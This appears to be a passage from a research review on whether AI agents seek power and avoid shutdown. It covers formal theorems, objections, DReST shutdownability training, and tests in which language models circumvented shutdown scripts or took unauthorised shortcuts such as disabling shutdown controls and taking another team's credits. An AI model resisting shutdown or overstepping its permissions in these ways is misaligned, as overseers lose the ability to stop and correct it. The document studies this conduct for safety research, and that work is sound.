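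Having several goals can raise $q$. Suppose an agent has five goals, each with an independent 30% chance of ruling out disempowerment, and one such goal is enough to prevent it. The probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. If the goals come from the same flawed training process, they may share its flaws, and the probability could be as low as 0.3. If we know nothing about the goals, they are as likely to rule out cooperation as any other option. Tarsney similarly suggests that an agent whose basic preferences we don't know is no more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it.

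So Thorstad's objection succeeds if we have evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. He thinks we do, because language models already show a good understanding of morality. In his 2024 paper, he also objects to treating a superintelligent agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to be described by basic reinforcement-learning models. Tarsney's framework avoids much of this objection, since its agents can have any utility function over outcomes. It doesn't answer the first objection, which depends on the empirical question of what goals training produces.

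### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer. The argument for existential risk needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people pursue some money, fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

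The counting theorems don't settle this, because they compare options without measuring what an agent would do or give up to get more of them. The gain from more options can shrink quickly. With a single objective and independent uniform rewards, increasing the number of places the agent can stay from one to nine raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.9, but increasing it from nine to 99 adds only 0.09. If taking the last ninety options would harm people, and the agent counts that harm as a loss of 0.1 per step, it does better on average by stopping at nine. So a modest concern for others can be enough to stop an agent from taking more options if it already has most of what it wants.

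An agent with one option would accept the same loss to get nine. An agent with no concern for people would take even a gain of 0.09 if it gave up nothing in return. Seeking power doesn't always take it away from others. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, so everyone has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that wants power for itself would also want to disempower others, but he notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough reason to worry.

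## What tests on trained agents show

The theorems start with an agent that already has a goal. In practice, developers choose a training reward, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network to earn more of it. Turner has since argued that the trained network need not pursue the reward. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The algorithm strengthens whatever processing led to the reward, and that processing was probably about rubbish and bins. The trained robot may aim to get rubbish into bins and never try to take over the button.

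If Turner is right, the form of the training reward doesn't determine the form of the learned goal. An agent trained with a single number could learn to balance several goals, and an agent trained with five numbers could learn to pursue only one. His argument is weaker for language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training could strengthen plans that aim directly at reward.

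### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar accept that an agent may not learn its training reward. They assume that it learns some goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then ask what the agent would do in a new situation.

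One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent went to the end of the level instead of the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. They make these assumptions:

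- The agent has learned a reward function, which training picked at random from the compatible set, with equal chances.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough that returning to some reachable state again and again is worth more than visiting it once.

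Training never involved the states beyond the new one, so rearranging the rewards among them gives another goal that is equally compatible with training. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal. With $n$ such states, at least $n$ compatible goals make avoiding shutdown optimal for each one that makes shutting down optimal. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if $n = 9$.

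The swap keeps the goal in the compatible set only if the agent's training behaviour remains optimal. This could fail if the agent could have reached one of the unvisited states during training by taking an action it never took. If the swap gave that state a large enough reward, taking the action would have been better than what the agent did.

The third assumption, that rewards are nonnegative, matters because the agent in this model receives the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent collects it at every later step. To add an example, suppose that the only alternative to shutdown is a state where the agent can stay forever, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that both rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Staying is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times as large, which happens 5% of the time. If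 the draws are between −1 and 0 instead, staying brings ten times the loss, and shutdown is better 95% of the time. This change amounts to subtracting 1 from every reward, which reverses the result here but has no effect on behaviour in Turner's model. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax.

Their proof doesn't need the learned goal to be scalar, though they state it that way. For example, an agent might judge each plan by the lower of its total rewards on two objectives. Shutdown gives $(8,6)$ once, and staying in another state gives $(1,0.5)$ per step, or $(10,5)$ in total. The agent shuts down because 6 is more than 5. If the two states' rewards are swapped, staying gives $(80,60)$ in total and shutdown gives $(1,0.5)$, so the agent stays on. The same step works for any rule that always ranks a plan higher when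 it gives more reward on every objective, provided that all rewards are positive and the agent doesn't randomize.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely, and he also rejects using Turner's count of rearranged rewards to predict behaviour. He argues that modern AI systems learn features such as theft and danger, which carry over to new cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, and systems could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way.

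This objection seems right about the count, because if goals depend on features that appeared in training, most rearrangements of the unvisited rewards produce goals that no network would learn. But a feature learned in training can still give an agent the wrong goal in new settings. The CoinRun agent learned to seek the end of the level, which was a simple, sensible-looking feature but the wrong one. Thorstad's argument removes the reason to expect a majority of $n/(n+1)$, but it doesn't show that the learned goal will be good.

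*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives an informal argument that training might favour dangerous goals. A system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalize anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would strengthen the misaligned goals behind it. This argument doesn't assume that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, and it applies equally to a system with several goals.

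### Agents trained to vary how long they run

Few experiments change the reward while keeping the environment the same. Some of them grew out of Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. Thornley and co-authors ran the first of these, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, with simple agents that move through a gridworld, a small grid of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

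Each of their gridworlds contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 if it ignores the button and a coin worth 4 if it presses it. Cullen and colleagues compare two training rewards. The default reward is the value of the coins, so it favours pressing the button every time. The other, called DReST, pays

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

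for a coin of value $c$. Here $m$ is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, so either coin in the example earns $2/2 = 4/4 = 1$ before the first factor applies. That factor discourages repetition. The agent plays a series of runs, $i$ is the number of the current run, $a$ is how many earlier runs had the same length, and $k$ is the number of lengths available.

Cullen and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.9$ in the gridworlds and grouped the runs into series of 32. With two possible lengths, the factor is 1 on the first run. On the second, it is 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. If the agent chose the same length every time, the factor would fall to 0.20 by the last run. Since the agent can't remember earlier runs, it does best by choosing the length at random.

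The researchers trained agents on 976 gridworlds with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained language models on written descriptions of similar choices. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split between two lengths.

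| Trained with DReST | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The two gridworld agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents with the default reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the two agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

An agent can score well on neutrality and still favour one length. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21% if the agent behaves the same way in every gridworld, and the score doesn't show which length it favours. Usefulness also doesn't count the coins an agent misses by ending early. In the two-coin example, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, and one that presses it half the time collects 3 on average, but both have a usefulness of 1.

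A more direct test of shutdown behaviour let the language models pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to a forum post also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying had been the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama, and DReST training reduced these shares to about 1% and 0%. This is a large change, and the models had not seen such costs in training. But Thornley's theory needs an agent that never pays, and Qwen still paid about 30% of the time.

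The default reward and DReST are both scalar, so these experiments don't compare scalar with vector-valued rewards. But they count against the idea that training on a scalar reward inevitably produces an agent that tries to keep running, since agents trained on DReST gave up some of the coins a longer run would have brought.

### Language models with objectives to balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) bears more directly on agents with several objectives. It tests language models in simple environments where they must track one or more objectives over many steps. Some tasks involve homeostasis, or keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. A model that maximizes the quantity fails these tasks. Other tasks require balancing objectives that have no upper limit.

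In a forum post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the runaway optimization familiar from discussions of the paperclip maximizer clearly occurs in language models too. Their report contradicts the common assumption that language models are safer than reinforcement learning agents in this respect because they predict text and don't persistently optimize anything.

This result means that designers who hope to make AI safer with several objectives can't assume that describing those objectives to a model will make it balance them. However, the experiment varies the task, not how the model was trained to combine rewards. It also concerns balance more than power, and a model can maximize the wrong quantity without acquiring resources or resisting shutdown.

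### Language models that could resist or cheat

In the best-known shutdown test, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the instruction made clear that models should comply even if this interrupted their task, but it fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

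That last instruction amounts to a strict ranking of objectives, with shutdown first, and it nearly eliminated the resistance. An instruction that ranked the maths problems first would presumably have increased the resistance, so the result doesn't show that ranking objectives in itself reduces it. Much of the original resistance may have come from confusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that it disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that the model could comply by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the instructions explained that a more capable system would replace the model.

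Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid such confusion in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds. It can cut usage or ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. In another, it has to save a machine-learning run that is about to be terminated to control costs, and the shortcut is to disable the shutdown controls.

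The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The policy allowed the shortcut in about 18 of the 86 runs, so the rate of actual violations was lower.

| Change to the task | Effect on the share of runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Official procedure can't succeed | +15.7 points |
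| Policy permits the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Policy is vague | +4.8 points |
| Success is critical | 0.0 points |
| Shortcut is permitted but no longer useful (compared with permitted and useful) | −7.6 points |

The last row is the best evidence here for instrumental behaviour, since models largely stopped taking a permitted shortcut once it no longer helped. But the experiment changed the environment and kept the goal of finishing the task, while the theorems vary the goal within a fixed environment. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that evidence about single tasks doesn't show that the same behaviour would serve many final goals.

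The tasks do give each model more than one requirement, since it must finish the work and obey the policy. The experiment can't show whether a model treats the policy as a strict limit or weighs it against the work. Raising the stakes had no effect, but the official procedure still worked in the high-stakes version, so a model that weighed the two had no reason to break the policy. In the version where the procedure was blocked, the stakes were only moderate. Combining high stakes with a blocked procedure would be more informative, because only a model that weighs the policy against the work should then break the policy more often.

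In the paper that introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for instrumental goals, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. The obvious comparison is with models trained on human feedback, but that training also maximizes a single score, so a difference between the two groups couldn't show what effect a vector-valued reward would have. The difference could come from what the score measures, how long the training lasted or which tasks it used.

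Newer shutdown tests use more realistic work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns existing records of agents at work, including coding benchmarks and logs from real developers, into shutdown tests. It covers seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When agents didn't comply, they sometimes said they were prioritizing the task. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, but an agent with separate rewards for the task and for helping its user could give the same reason.

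### Changing only how objectives are combined

None of these experiments changes the rule that combines the rewards while keeping the environment, the network and the individual rewards the same. A small test could use the fork from the discussion of nonlinear rules, with shutdown on one branch and $X$ and $Y$ on the other. Shutdown is optimal there under a sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 only if its rewards are $(1,0)$, and under the minimum at each state only if they are $(0.4,0.4)$.

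Researchers who tested only arrangements with $(0.4,0.4)$ at shutdown might report that taking the minimum at each state makes agents accept shutdown but a weighted sum doesn't. If they tested only those with $(1,0)$ at shutdown, they would report the reverse. They would have to train agents on every arrangement of the rewards to learn about the rule itself.

Researchers would also need to check that each agent had learned its objective. Suppose shutdown gives $(0.4,0.4)$ and an agent maximizes the smaller of its two long-run average rewards. It avoids shutdown only because alternating between $X$ and $Y$ scores 0.5. An agent that never learned to alternate would shut down, because shutdown scores 0.4 and staying at either state scores 0. The researchers could then mistake a failure to learn for a safety benefit of having two objectives.
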